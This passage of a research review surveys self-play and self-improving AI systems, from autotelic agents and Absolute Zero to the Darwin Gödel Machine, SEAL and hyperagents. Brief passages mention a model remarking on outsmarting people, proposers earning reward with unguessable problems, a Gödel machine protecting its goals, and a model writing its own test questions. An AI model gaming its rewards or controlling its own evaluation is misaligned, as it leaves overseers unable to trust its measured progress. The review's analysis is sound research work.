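The objection is right about these systems, but some agents learn part of what engineers usually supply. Colas and colleagues describe agents that use images as goals and learn to generate new ones from what they have already seen. Some also learn their own scoring rule, for instance by estimating how many steps separate one situation from another. Their main limitation is that they can set only goals that resemble their past experience. An agent called IMAGINE gets around this by recombining the words of goals it already knows. After learning to grasp a red ball and to grow a blue plant, it could set itself the goal of growing a red plant, even if it had never seen one. This improved its exploration and its ability to generalize.

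Describing goals in words also makes it possible to leave out details the agent can't control. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, point out that an agent trying to reproduce a picture of a garden might also try to reproduce the colour of the sky, which the instruction "go to the garden" doesn't mention. The agent still inherits a human view of what matters, since people made the language.

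Learning what is interesting is harder for an agent than learning goals. It could learn which signals lead to the most useful skills, but someone would have to define "useful". Language models partly solve this because they have learned from text roughly what people find interesting. Human influence is then less direct, but still present.

In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent that decided what to do without any regard for people would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose agents that choose their own goals but let a teacher influence the choice. Their model is guided play, in which an adult steers a child's exploration without dictating it. They say researchers believe guided play teaches children more than either instruction or free play alone.

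### When learning never runs out

An agent can choose its own goals and still run out of new things to learn. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer. The products, which they call artifacts, can be designs, proofs or skills. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T with

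$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

and learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

Suppose a student watches a system design aircraft. After seeing ten designs, she predicts the 20th with an error of 3 and the 40th with an error of 5, so later designs are harder for her to predict. After she has seen 15, her error on the 20th falls to 2, so studying earlier designs helps. If both patterns continue, the system is open-ended for her. It would not be open-ended for a mouse, which would find the designs novel but could not learn from them, or for an alien who already knew everything about aircraft and would find nothing new.

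A television showing static fails this test because once the observer has learned how the static is distributed, they have nothing more to discover. If somebody keeps switching to unrelated channels, the pictures stay novel, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

AdA, an agent that learns from a set of 25 billion tasks, counts as open-ended only for a limited time. Its skills begin to level off after about a month of training because the tasks are not varied enough and its network is too small. POET would also stop producing anything new once its agents could cross every terrain that its program can describe. Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI, which would have to keep making discoveries that people had not made.

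Their definition doesn't depend on who chooses the goals. They count AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as open-ended for human players, even though people chose the game and decided what counted as winning. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from.

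## Language models that write their own training problems

AlphaGo could learn from games against itself because the rules of Go determine who has won. In self-play training of language models, the two roles are a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which answers them. A new problem has no answer key, so the system needs a way to tell which answers are right.

### The Absolute Zero Reasoner

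Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, describe a system that gets its answer key by running computer programs. In their Absolute Zero Reasoner, one language model is both proposer and solver, and ordinary software that runs Python code acts as judge. Every problem involves a program, an input, and the output that the program produces from that input. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing, so there are three types of task:

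1. Predict the output. Given a program that adds up a list of numbers and doubles the total, and the input [1, 4], the solver should answer 10.
2. Find an input. Given the same program and the output 10, the solver could answer [1, 4] or [2, 3]. The judge runs the program on the suggested input and accepts any that produces 10.
3. Write the program. The solver sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description. The judge tests its program on other pairs too, so a program that merely lists the visible answers fails.

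For the first two types, the proposer is shown some of its earlier problems, is told to write something different, and writes a program and an input. The judge runs the program to get the output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain packages that could do damage, or give different outputs when run twice. The solver then attempts the problems that passed, and training adjusts the model's weights using the rewards from both roles. Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and report that the model could have started without it.

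The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is right. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each problem. If it gets two right, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75, and if it gets one right, the reward is 0.875. If it gets none or all eight right, the proposer receives nothing. The reward is highest for the hardest problems that the solver can sometimes solve.

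Slightly easier problems give the proposer a higher average reward because the solver is less likely to fail every attempt by chance. If the solver has a one-in-eight chance of success on each attempt, it fails all eight 34% of the time, and the proposer's average reward is 0.53. If the chance is one in four, the solver fails all eight only 10% of the time, and the average reward is 0.65. With eight attempts, the average reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right about 26% of the time.

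Because this formula measures difficulty and not learning progress, it can reward problems whose answers the solver can only guess. For example, a program that thoroughly scrambles its input and reports whether the result is odd would pass all the judge's checks. The solver would guess right about half the time, so the proposer would keep earning about 0.5.

The main experiment used a version of the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and extra training on code. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best competing model trained on problems that people had collected. Its mathematics score improved more (from 23.9 to 39.1) than its coding score (from 56.6 to 61.6), although all the training problems were about code.

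The comparison with the rival is less clear than it looks from the averages, because the rival started from the general version of Qwen2.5. Starting from that version, the Absolute Zero Reasoner scored 46.8 and the rival 48.6. Among models that started from the coding version, the best one trained on collected problems scored only 44.3. The results are good evidence that self-written problems can compete with collected ones, but not that they are generally better.

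Larger coding models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from a different family, gained 3.2 points from its own problems and 4.5 from collected ones. It also occasionally wrote alarming remarks about outsmarting people.

The "zero" in the system's name means that it used no training problems from outside. People still supplied a model already trained on a huge amount of text and code, and they chose the three types of task, the judge, and the formulas for the rewards. Of the four choices, people made two, the measure of success and the learning procedure, and set limits on the system's own choice of data and tasks.

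### Where the right answers come from

Python can't check the answers to most questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead. It makes two copies of a base model and trains one to write mathematics questions and the other to solve them. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. This works if the solver's wrong answers vary. If four of the ten answers are 12 and the other six are all different, 12 is probably right. But if the solver usually makes the same mistake, that mistake counts as correct and training reinforces it.

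The vote became less reliable as the questions got harder. Judged against OpenAI's GPT-4o, 79% of the answers chosen by vote were right in the first round of training and 63% in the third. A solver saved after the first round got 59% of that round's questions right, but 47% of the third round's.

R-Zero nevertheless raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9. Training the same model on problems with human-labelled answers gave 50.6, so the self-written questions were almost as useful. A model trained first on its own questions and then on the human-labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than one trained only on the human-labelled problems.

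Human writing can supply the answers even if nobody writes questions. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The same model then tries to answer the question without seeing the passage. This addresses two weaknesses that Liu and colleagues see in methods like R-Zero. Errors in invented questions and answers build up as a model trains on them, and a proposer that knows only what the solver knows can't easily challenge it.

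The document-based method improved four base models by 5.7 to 11.9 points on average, and beat both R-Zero and Absolute Zero on all four. The comparison is fairly strong because the same team trained all the systems. But the documents contain a lot of human knowledge, so the result is also evidence that a self-directed learner benefits from human-written material.

Other methods use specialized tools. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses software that computes the best solution to an optimization problem, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents with an external search environment. In *SAGE*, the proposer has to solve its own problem. It earns a reward only if its answer is right and its opponent's is wrong, so it gains nothing by writing impossible problems. In *Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments*, the model takes on more of the designer's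 job by writing the environments it practises in.

Some questions have no single right answer. *SCOPE* (2026) gives an example about the cargo ship El Faro, which sank in a hurricane in 2015. In the first round, the proposer asked which hurricane it was and how many of the crew died, both of which were in the document it had just read. By the third round, it was asking whether the loss was an unavoidable accident or a preventable failure, which the solver could answer well only by finding the results of the investigation. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge together with the proposer and solver. Such a judge extends self-play to more subjects, but unlike a Python interpreter, it may develop the same blind spots as the solver.

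### Difficulty and variety

The methods differ on how hard a problem should be. The table applies three of the reward formulas to a problem that the solver attempts eight times, leaving out penalties for repetition or bad formatting. R-Zero counts an answer as right if it matches the majority vote.

| Right answers out of 8 | Absolute Zero Reasoner | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
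| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The argument for aiming at a 50% success rate is that the solver's rewards then vary most, which gives the strongest training signal. The exact target may not matter much. When Chae, Alam and Rastogi (*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, 2025) gave the Absolute Zero Reasoner a reward with the same shape as R-Zero's, its final accuracy fell by 2%.

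Removing bad problems seems to matter more. R-Zero writes 8,000 questions in each round and keeps those on which three to seven of the model's ten answers match the most common answer. This removes questions that are too easy and many that are ambiguous or make no sense, because the answers to those tend to be scattered. Without the filter, the model's average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

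A proposer can also keep writing one kind of problem that earns a high reward. R-Zero discourages this by grouping questions with similar wording and lowering each question's reward by its group's share of the batch. If 32 of 128 questions are near copies of one another, each loses 0.25. Without this penalty, the average mathematics score fell by 3.3 points.

Comparing words does not catch a problem that returns in a new disguise, such as a question about a train's speed that becomes one about a cyclist's. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, describes a method called Prism that sorts questions into 128 groups by meaning and remembers across rounds how often the proposer has visited each group. The reward is

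$$r(q) = g(q)\left(1 + 5\,e^{-n/\bar{n}}\right)$$

where g(q) is highest when the solver gets question q right 75% of the time, n is the number of recent questions in the same group, and n̄ is the average for all groups. At the ideal difficulty, a question from a group of average popularity earns 2.8, one from a group three times as popular earns 1.2, and one from an unvisited group earns 6. A question that is too hard or too easy earns nothing, however unusual its topic.

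Prism beat five other self-training methods, including R-Zero, on six of seven mathematics tests. On the test using problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, it beat R-Zero by 4 points. But it still relies on people's idea of what mathematics covers, because Mishra defined the groups using about 12,500 existing problems. A proposer could not earn a bonus for discovering a topic missing from that collection.

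Another way to keep questions varied is to show the proposer a few human-labelled examples, as *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) does. Mishra says this delays the plateau but shifts the questions towards topics that people chose. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) trains several versions of the solver and gives the proposer extra reward for questions on which the versions disagree, much like the committees of models in active learning.

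### What a trained proposer adds

A model may benefit from practice problems without being good at choosing them. Both Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues therefore also ran their systems without training the proposer. The table gives average scores on mathematics and coding for the Absolute Zero Reasoner and on mathematics alone for R-Zero.

| System and starting model | Before training | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
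|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero Reasoner, Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3 8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker 3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker 8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Training the proposer helped every time, but its share of the total gain ranged from a fifth for the Absolute Zero Reasoner to almost three quarters for the larger OctoThinker model. Even without this training, the problems a proposer writes are far from random, because the model has already learned from many problems that people thought worth writing. The figures therefore show how much a model gains from learning to propose better problems, not the full value of its judgement.

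A proposer that adapts to the solver can be more useful than a more capable one that does not. Liu and colleagues compared their system with one in which a fixed model with 32 billion weights wrote the questions. The smaller models learned more from their own questions than from the larger model's. To check that both roles were improving, the team also tested later versions of each role against an early version of the other. The early solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% on later proposers' questions, while the success rate on the early proposer's questions rose from 55% to 85% with later solvers.

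### Plateau and collapse

A model trained on problems it writes itself can improve at first and then get worse. In R-Zero, a model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round. A model with 4 billion weights improved for three rounds, then lost 2.6 points in the fourth, though it was still better than before training. The larger size delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

Wrong answers in the training data don't fully explain this. The smallest model started getting worse when 71% of its answers chosen by vote were right, while the 4-billion-weight model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety or exaggerate its biases. Using one set of weights for both roles made the problem worse. The shared model peaked after the first round, and its votes were less accurate throughout.

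In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) identify the filter on new problems as the most important safeguard. They trained a 4-billion-weight model to predict the output of Python programs, in a set-up like the Absolute Zero Reasoner's. The strict filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With this filter, accuracy rose from 14% to 67–71%, even when the solver's reward depended only on agreement among its own answers. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried.

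Rewarding agreement causes the collapse because common answers score well even when they are wrong. The solver answers each problem 16 times, and each answer's reward is the fraction of the 16 that match it. If 12 answers are "7", each of those gets 0.75. Training makes "7" more common until all the answers agree and get the same reward, which leaves nothing to correct. Without the filter, the solver reached almost perfect agreement within about 200 steps but was wrong nearly every time.

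Rewarding solvers for correct answers did not prevent the collapse on Python either. The unfiltered proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance details such as random ordering, so there was often no stable answer to learn. Pu and colleagues confirmed this with a small invented language in which every valid program gives exactly one whole number. Without a filter, solvers rewarded for correct answers in this language stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement still got worse.

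More accurate information can even speed up the failure. When the solver's reward depended on agreement among its own answers and there was no filter, the model collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used the real output of each program. This proposer writes cleaner problems, and the solver's answers to those agree more easily.

Developers could miss the early stages of a collapse. Admitting 5% of the programs that failed the check barely changed test accuracy, but the gap between how often the solver agreed with itself and how often it was right grew from 0.16 to 0.44. At 40%, the model's accuracy at predicting outputs fell to 0.4%. Its average on a broader mix of tests was still close to where it had started, so developers tracking only that average would have missed the collapse.

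The filter prevents collapse, but learning still plateaus. In one of the filtered runs, the model learned quickly for the first 160 steps, while the proposer supplied new problems. It then learned more slowly until step 440 by practising old ones, and hardly at all after that. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside to keep the model learning, which would make its training less self-directed.

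### Whether the starting model sets a ceiling

Self-play might only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. With 50 attempts, it has a 99.5% chance of solving it at least once. Training that raises the 10% to 60% is very useful, but the model could already solve the problem. Researchers therefore compare models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for both small and large k.

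Chae and colleagues did this with the 3- and 7-billion-weight versions of the Absolute Zero Reasoner. The trained models did better than the base models when k was small but worse when it was large. The difference at large k was not statistically significant, so it isn't clear that self-play removed any abilities, and there was no sign that it added any.

The proposer's questions became harder over training, as intended. The outputs of both the proposer and the solver became more predictable, the solver's more so, and predictability rose more slowly when the proposer was not trained. A model that always answers in the same way rarely finds a new method, so this loss of variety could itself cause a plateau.

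Chae and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for a ceiling. Training of this kind changes the probability of giving answer y to problem x roughly as follows:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\; w_t(y, x)}{Z_t(x)}$$

The weight w is larger for answers that earn more reward, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the value of w. If the base model could never produce a correct solution, self-play alone cannot make it do so.

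The proof is correct, but it sets a weak limit in practice because language models normally give every text some probability above zero. Chae and colleagues extend the argument to very unlikely answers by showing that one step can multiply their total probability by no more than a fixed factor. But these increases can compound over many steps. If each step raised an answer's probability by 10%, an answer with a one-in-a-million chance would become nearly certain after 145 steps.

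The more serious obstacle is that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem will almost never solve it in eight attempts, so there is no correct answer to reward. Practice on easier problems could help, because all the model's answers depend on the same weights, so training on an easier problem can make the solution to a harder one more likely.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a much longer run, with 3,323 problems in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. For each target problem the solver has not yet solved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores the new problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a reward for difficulty, so a problem of the right difficulty earns nothing if the Guide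 scores it zero.

After 200 rounds and about 1,600 attempts at each target problem, a 7-billion-weight model had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-weight model from the same family did in four attempts at each. The unequal number of attempts makes this comparison less informative than two others. The method solved more targets than repeated sampling from the untrained starting model, and curves fitted to the results put its eventual solve rate 7% above that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets.

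The method also solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 problems that the reinforcement learning run never solved. Part of this may be luck, since a second reinforcement learning run might have solved some of them too, and part may be because the self-play run was twice as long. Overall, the results are good evidence that self-written problems can take a model beyond what many more attempts or ordinary training would achieve. They do not refute the mathematical argument, because the starting model may have given the new proofs a tiny probability.

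Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out what sustained the learning. Without the Guide, the proposer eventually wrote conclusions nearly ten times as long as those of the target problems, and over 80% of them were strings of alternatives joined by "or". The solver could prove many of these, but they helped little with the targets. Even so, the Guide raised the estimated final solve rate only from 65.5% to 67.1%. An untrained proposer did worse than either version, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote.

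The solver's training method also mattered. With one common method, the solver's answers became so uniform that it solved each problem either every time or never. The proposer then earned no reward and stopped learning.

The target problems, which people had supplied, made the largest difference. A proposer that did not see them and had no Guide wrote plenty of problems of suitable difficulty, but the solver ended up no better at the targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers also shaped the Guide's judgement by reading the generated problems during a long trial run, noting their flaws, and rewriting the Guide's instructions to mark down problems with those flaws.

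## Systems that change how they learn

Self-play changes the problems a model practises on, but people still choose the procedure that uses that practice to improve the model's weights. Some systems change part of that procedure themselves. Researchers call this self-improvement, a term they also use for two simpler things.

A system can get better at a task by practising it in the same way many times. It can also improve its tools or keep notes on what went wrong. Or it can get better at improving, for example by learning how to test a new tool so that the next one takes less time to get right. The Absolute Zero Reasoner only practises, since its weights change while its training method stays the same. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, adds to its tools by storing code for later use.

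Improvement is recursive only when a system gets better at improving, so that each gain helps produce the next. A rising score alone does not show this. A system that gains 4 points in its first week and 4 more in its second, for example, may have a fixed method that has not yet run out of easy gains. Finding out would require giving the second week's work to the original version of the improver and checking whether it gains less.

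### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with a method for acting in the world, which need not be a good one, and a method for searching for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, the rewards it can earn and whatever its designers know about its environment. Its utility at time t is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, which ends at time T:

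$$u_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r_\tau\right]$$

The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

$$u_t(\text{rewrite now}) > u_t(\text{keep searching})$$

When it finds such a pair, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace even the proof searcher.

Suppose the machine's expected total reward is 100 if it never changes and 110 if it adopts a certain rewrite. It cannot switch on that basis alone, because keeping its present code also lets it continue searching. If the search would soon find a rewrite that brings the total to 130, waiting is worth more than 110, and sound axioms allow no proof in favour of the first rewrite. Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal because each has a higher expected reward than waiting. The proof also takes account of later rewrites, since they affect the expected reward too.

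The machine may change its definition of reward, but only if the change is better by its current definition. It therefore protects its final goals, as Bostrom expects intelligent agents to do. It may still give up its ability to learn. If repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time.

The guarantee covers only rewrites whose value the machine can prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some rewrites that would help it. Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much about such cases either. His reply is less convincing outside mathematics, because people often adopt changes they have tested but cannot prove to be good.

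Time is a more immediate obstacle. The starting search divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, and longer programs get much smaller shares. If the programming language had ten instructions, a program 20 instructions long would get 1/10²⁰ of the time. If that program needed one second to write its proof, the search would take about three trillion years to finish running it. The machine could switch to a faster search, but the starting search would first have to find a proof that switching was worthwhile.

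Models that can solve open problems in mathematics might shorten the search for a proof that a change is worthwhile, but they would still need suitable axioms. The proof may be easy if the change doubles the speed of a subroutine. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more typical case, in which a new tool for running tests may help one language model and hinder another, depending on how each was trained. Nobody has axioms from which to deduce which will happen.

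### Testing in place of proof

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Gödel machine was not feasible to build until capable language-model agents arrived. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses such an agent and replaces proof with testing. It makes a change, runs the new version on a coding benchmark and records the score.

The process starts with one coding agent, consisting of a language model whose weights never change, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Even low-scoring agents keep some chance of selection, because a change that does not help immediately may make a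 later improvement possible. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than the agents they came from.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks the system solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. On Polyglot, which has programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had added more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for trying a task several times and having a model pick the best attempt. These changes also improved results with a model that was not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

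Testing takes much less work than proof but is less reliable. An agent that solves 40% of tasks on average will, by chance alone, score below 33% or above 47% on about a third of 50-task tests. Choosing the highest scorer therefore favours lucky agents as well as good ones. This may partly explain why the best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used to select it but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

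A test also measures only how well the new agent solves tasks now, whereas Schmidhuber's proof would cover everything the change leads to later. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, designed to narrow this gap. It guides the search by how productive an agent and all its descendants are as a group, which biologists call a clade.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. In the first, the original agent, rather than its improved successors, made all the changes. This version made progress early on but soon levelled off. In the second, the system kept only the latest working agent, and one bad change made later progress harder. The full system scored higher than either version on both benchmarks.

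The levelling-off is evidence of recursion, since it suggests that the evolved agents were better at making changes than the original. But this recursion depends on the fact that editing an agent is itself a coding task. An agent that gets better at coding therefore probably gets better at editing itself, whereas one that gets better at writing poetry would have no such advantage.

### A model that writes its own lessons

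*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a system that, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, changes the language model's weights. Given something new to learn, the model writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and sometimes instructions such as how large the weight adjustments should be. A fixed program then uses the self-edit to train the model.

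In one experiment with SEAL, a model with 7 billion weights read a passage and wrote down some of its implications. An inner loop trained the model on these notes, and the model then answered questions without seeing the passage. An outer loop used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers, which made the model more likely to write notes of that kind. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

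| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's untrained notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and notes by the model after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Learning to write better notes added 7.3 points with single passages but only 2.8 with 200 passages. Much of the benefit over reading the passage alone therefore came from simply writing notes, which the model could do before it learned to write better ones.

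In the other experiment, a smaller model learned to solve visual puzzles. It saw a few solved examples and chose how long to train and how to vary the examples for practice, for instance by rotating or flipping them. After reinforcement learning, 29 of its 40 choices (72.5%) led to the right answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before. But the final test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. The researchers had also picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings chosen by people.

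SEAL improves part of its own method of learning, but it does so through a fixed outer procedure. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system. SEAL's self-edits, however, can specify only data and settings. In the reading experiment, rounds of reinforcement learning after the second brought diminishing gains.

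SEAL also has difficulty learning continuously. As the model trained on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Testing a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because SEAL has to train and test a model each time. Someone also has to supply the test questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own, which would give it some control over how its success is measured.

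### Training models to train models

An agent can learn to train another model instead of learning to adjust itself. Several projects from 2026 measure this with PostTrainBench, in which an agent typically has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small base model's performance on a given task.

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) turned experienced engineers' knowledge into workflows, rules and scripts for the agent to follow, without changing its weights. For example, the agent must do a small trial run before a large one and log each experiment. In *RSI-Master*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) also left the weights unchanged but divided the work. Some copies of the agent run experiments, others check their conclusions against the records, and a main agent decides what to investigate next. Without the checkers, the system's average score fell from 54.5 to 44.7.

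Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, changed the agent's weights by fine-tuning GLM-5.3, a large language model, on 350 complete records of agents training models. Because even successful runs contain mistakes, GLM-5.3 graded the decisions in each record. The best version of the agent learned only from the parts without poor decisions. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, fine-tuned two smaller agents on records of stronger models at work.

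The table gives PostTrainBench scores. The projects used different versions of the test and different ways of averaging, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Project and agent | What the researchers changed | Comparison score | New score | Base models the agent trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTrainess, GPT-5.4 | Instructions and scripts | 23.2 | 26.9 | Four |
| AutoTrainess, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Instructions and scripts | 12.1 | 19.6 | Four |
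| RSI-Master, Kimi K3 | Organization of the work | 46.5 (best rival system) | 54.5 | One |
| RSI-Prime, GLM-5.3 | The agent's weights | 36.6 | 48.2 | One |
| RSI-Dojo, Qwen3.6-35B | The agent's weights | 13.1 | 30.0 | Four |

Much of what the RSI-Dojo agent learned was how to avoid basic errors, such as failing to set the marker at which a model stops writing. Before fine-tuning, it completed at least one training run in 15 of 28 settings and improved the target model in 11. Afterwards, it completed at least one run in all 28 and improved the model in 26. It did not learn strategies that were missing from its examples. Large gains on one writing test often come from having the small model imitate a larger one, but no example showed this, and the agent stayed weak on that test.

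The RSI-Prime agent improved at all six tasks, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The original GLM-5.3 had three runs at each task, and its scores on a writing test ranged from 25.8 to 52.6, so the fine-tuned agent's 49.5 on that test could be luck. Its 50.2 on questions about health is much more convincing, because the original never scored above 26.4. The health questions account for nearly half of the overall gain. The training records also included material related to the only coding test among the six, so the gain there is less informative.

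A skill at training models would be most useful if it worked on base models the agent had never trained. RSI-Prime's test used only one base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, so it provides no evidence on this. The RSI-Dojo agent's score rose by 16 to 18 points with each of four base models, so its skill is at least not limited to one of them. Success with a model absent from all the training records would be stronger evidence that the skill transfers to new models.

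Results are mixed for the systems that did not change the agent's weights. With GPT-5.4, AutoTrainess raised the scores of three base models and slightly lowered the score of the fourth. RSI-Master also worked on a base model with 35 billion weights. On a coding test, its version scored higher than the one human developers had trained (41.2 to 37.4), but it scored lower on a mathematics competition (73.3 to 83.3).

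Advice that helps one agent may also hinder another. In tests by Du and colleagues, Kimi K3 scored 30.8 with AutoTrainess and 43.7 in Claude Code, an ordinary coding program. AutoTrainess is a rival to their own system, so an independent comparison would be more reliable.

None of these results shows recursive self-improvement. A trained agent that improves a smaller model has not improved itself, and researchers ran the training that improved the agent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use their trained agents to produce improved successors.

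### Does the improved system improve faster?

A test for recursion has to compare improvers. Let G(m, B) be the gain that an improver m produces on a new task with a computing budget of B. Call the original improver m₀, the version after one round of self-improvement m₁, and the version after another round m₂. Recursive improvement requires

$$G(m_1, B) > G(m_0, B) \quad \text{and} \quad G(m_2, B) > G(m_1, B)$$

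For the improvement to accelerate, the second difference must also be larger than the first:

$$G(m_2, B) - G(m_1, B) > G(m_1, B) - G(m_0, B)$$

The budget has to stay the same because an improver that runs twice as many experiments may find more improvements without being any better at finding them.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) comes close to testing the first of these inequalities. Its system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a fixed program gave each agent instructions on what kind of change to make. A hyperagent combines the code that solves tasks and the code that makes changes in one program, and can edit all of it.

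Over 100 rounds, hyperagents worked on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They also changed their method for making changes. Some began to record every version's score and keep notes on what had gone wrong, for example that one version rejected too many papers and the correction then accepted too many.

The researchers then moved these hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to math olympiad problems. To measure each improver's skill, they stopped it from changing itself and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. The table shows the median gain in accuracy over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

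| What came from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The code that solves tasks | 0.10 |
| The code that makes changes | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This result is good evidence that the system had become better at improving, and that the skill carried over to a different subject. By contrast, agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the earlier tasks gained nothing on the new one.

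But the large gap partly reflects a low starting point. The original grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so an improver that fixed the format could gain a lot at once. When all the hyperagents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, those from the earlier runs reached 0.64 and new ones reached 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier experience gave a head start, but the experiment did not show that it improved the final result.

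Runs with the same number of rounds may also use different amounts of computation, since an improver that keeps long notes and rereads them may do more work in each round. A full accounting would include the computation used in the earlier runs, because a better improver is worth having only if it saves more computation than it took to produce. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

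The September 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* similarly concludes that existing studies show systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. These studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The November versions of the hyperagent and RSI-Dojo papers do not change this conclusion, because the hyperagent paper leaves open whether improvement accelerates and the RSI-Dojo paper stops before an agent trains its own successor.

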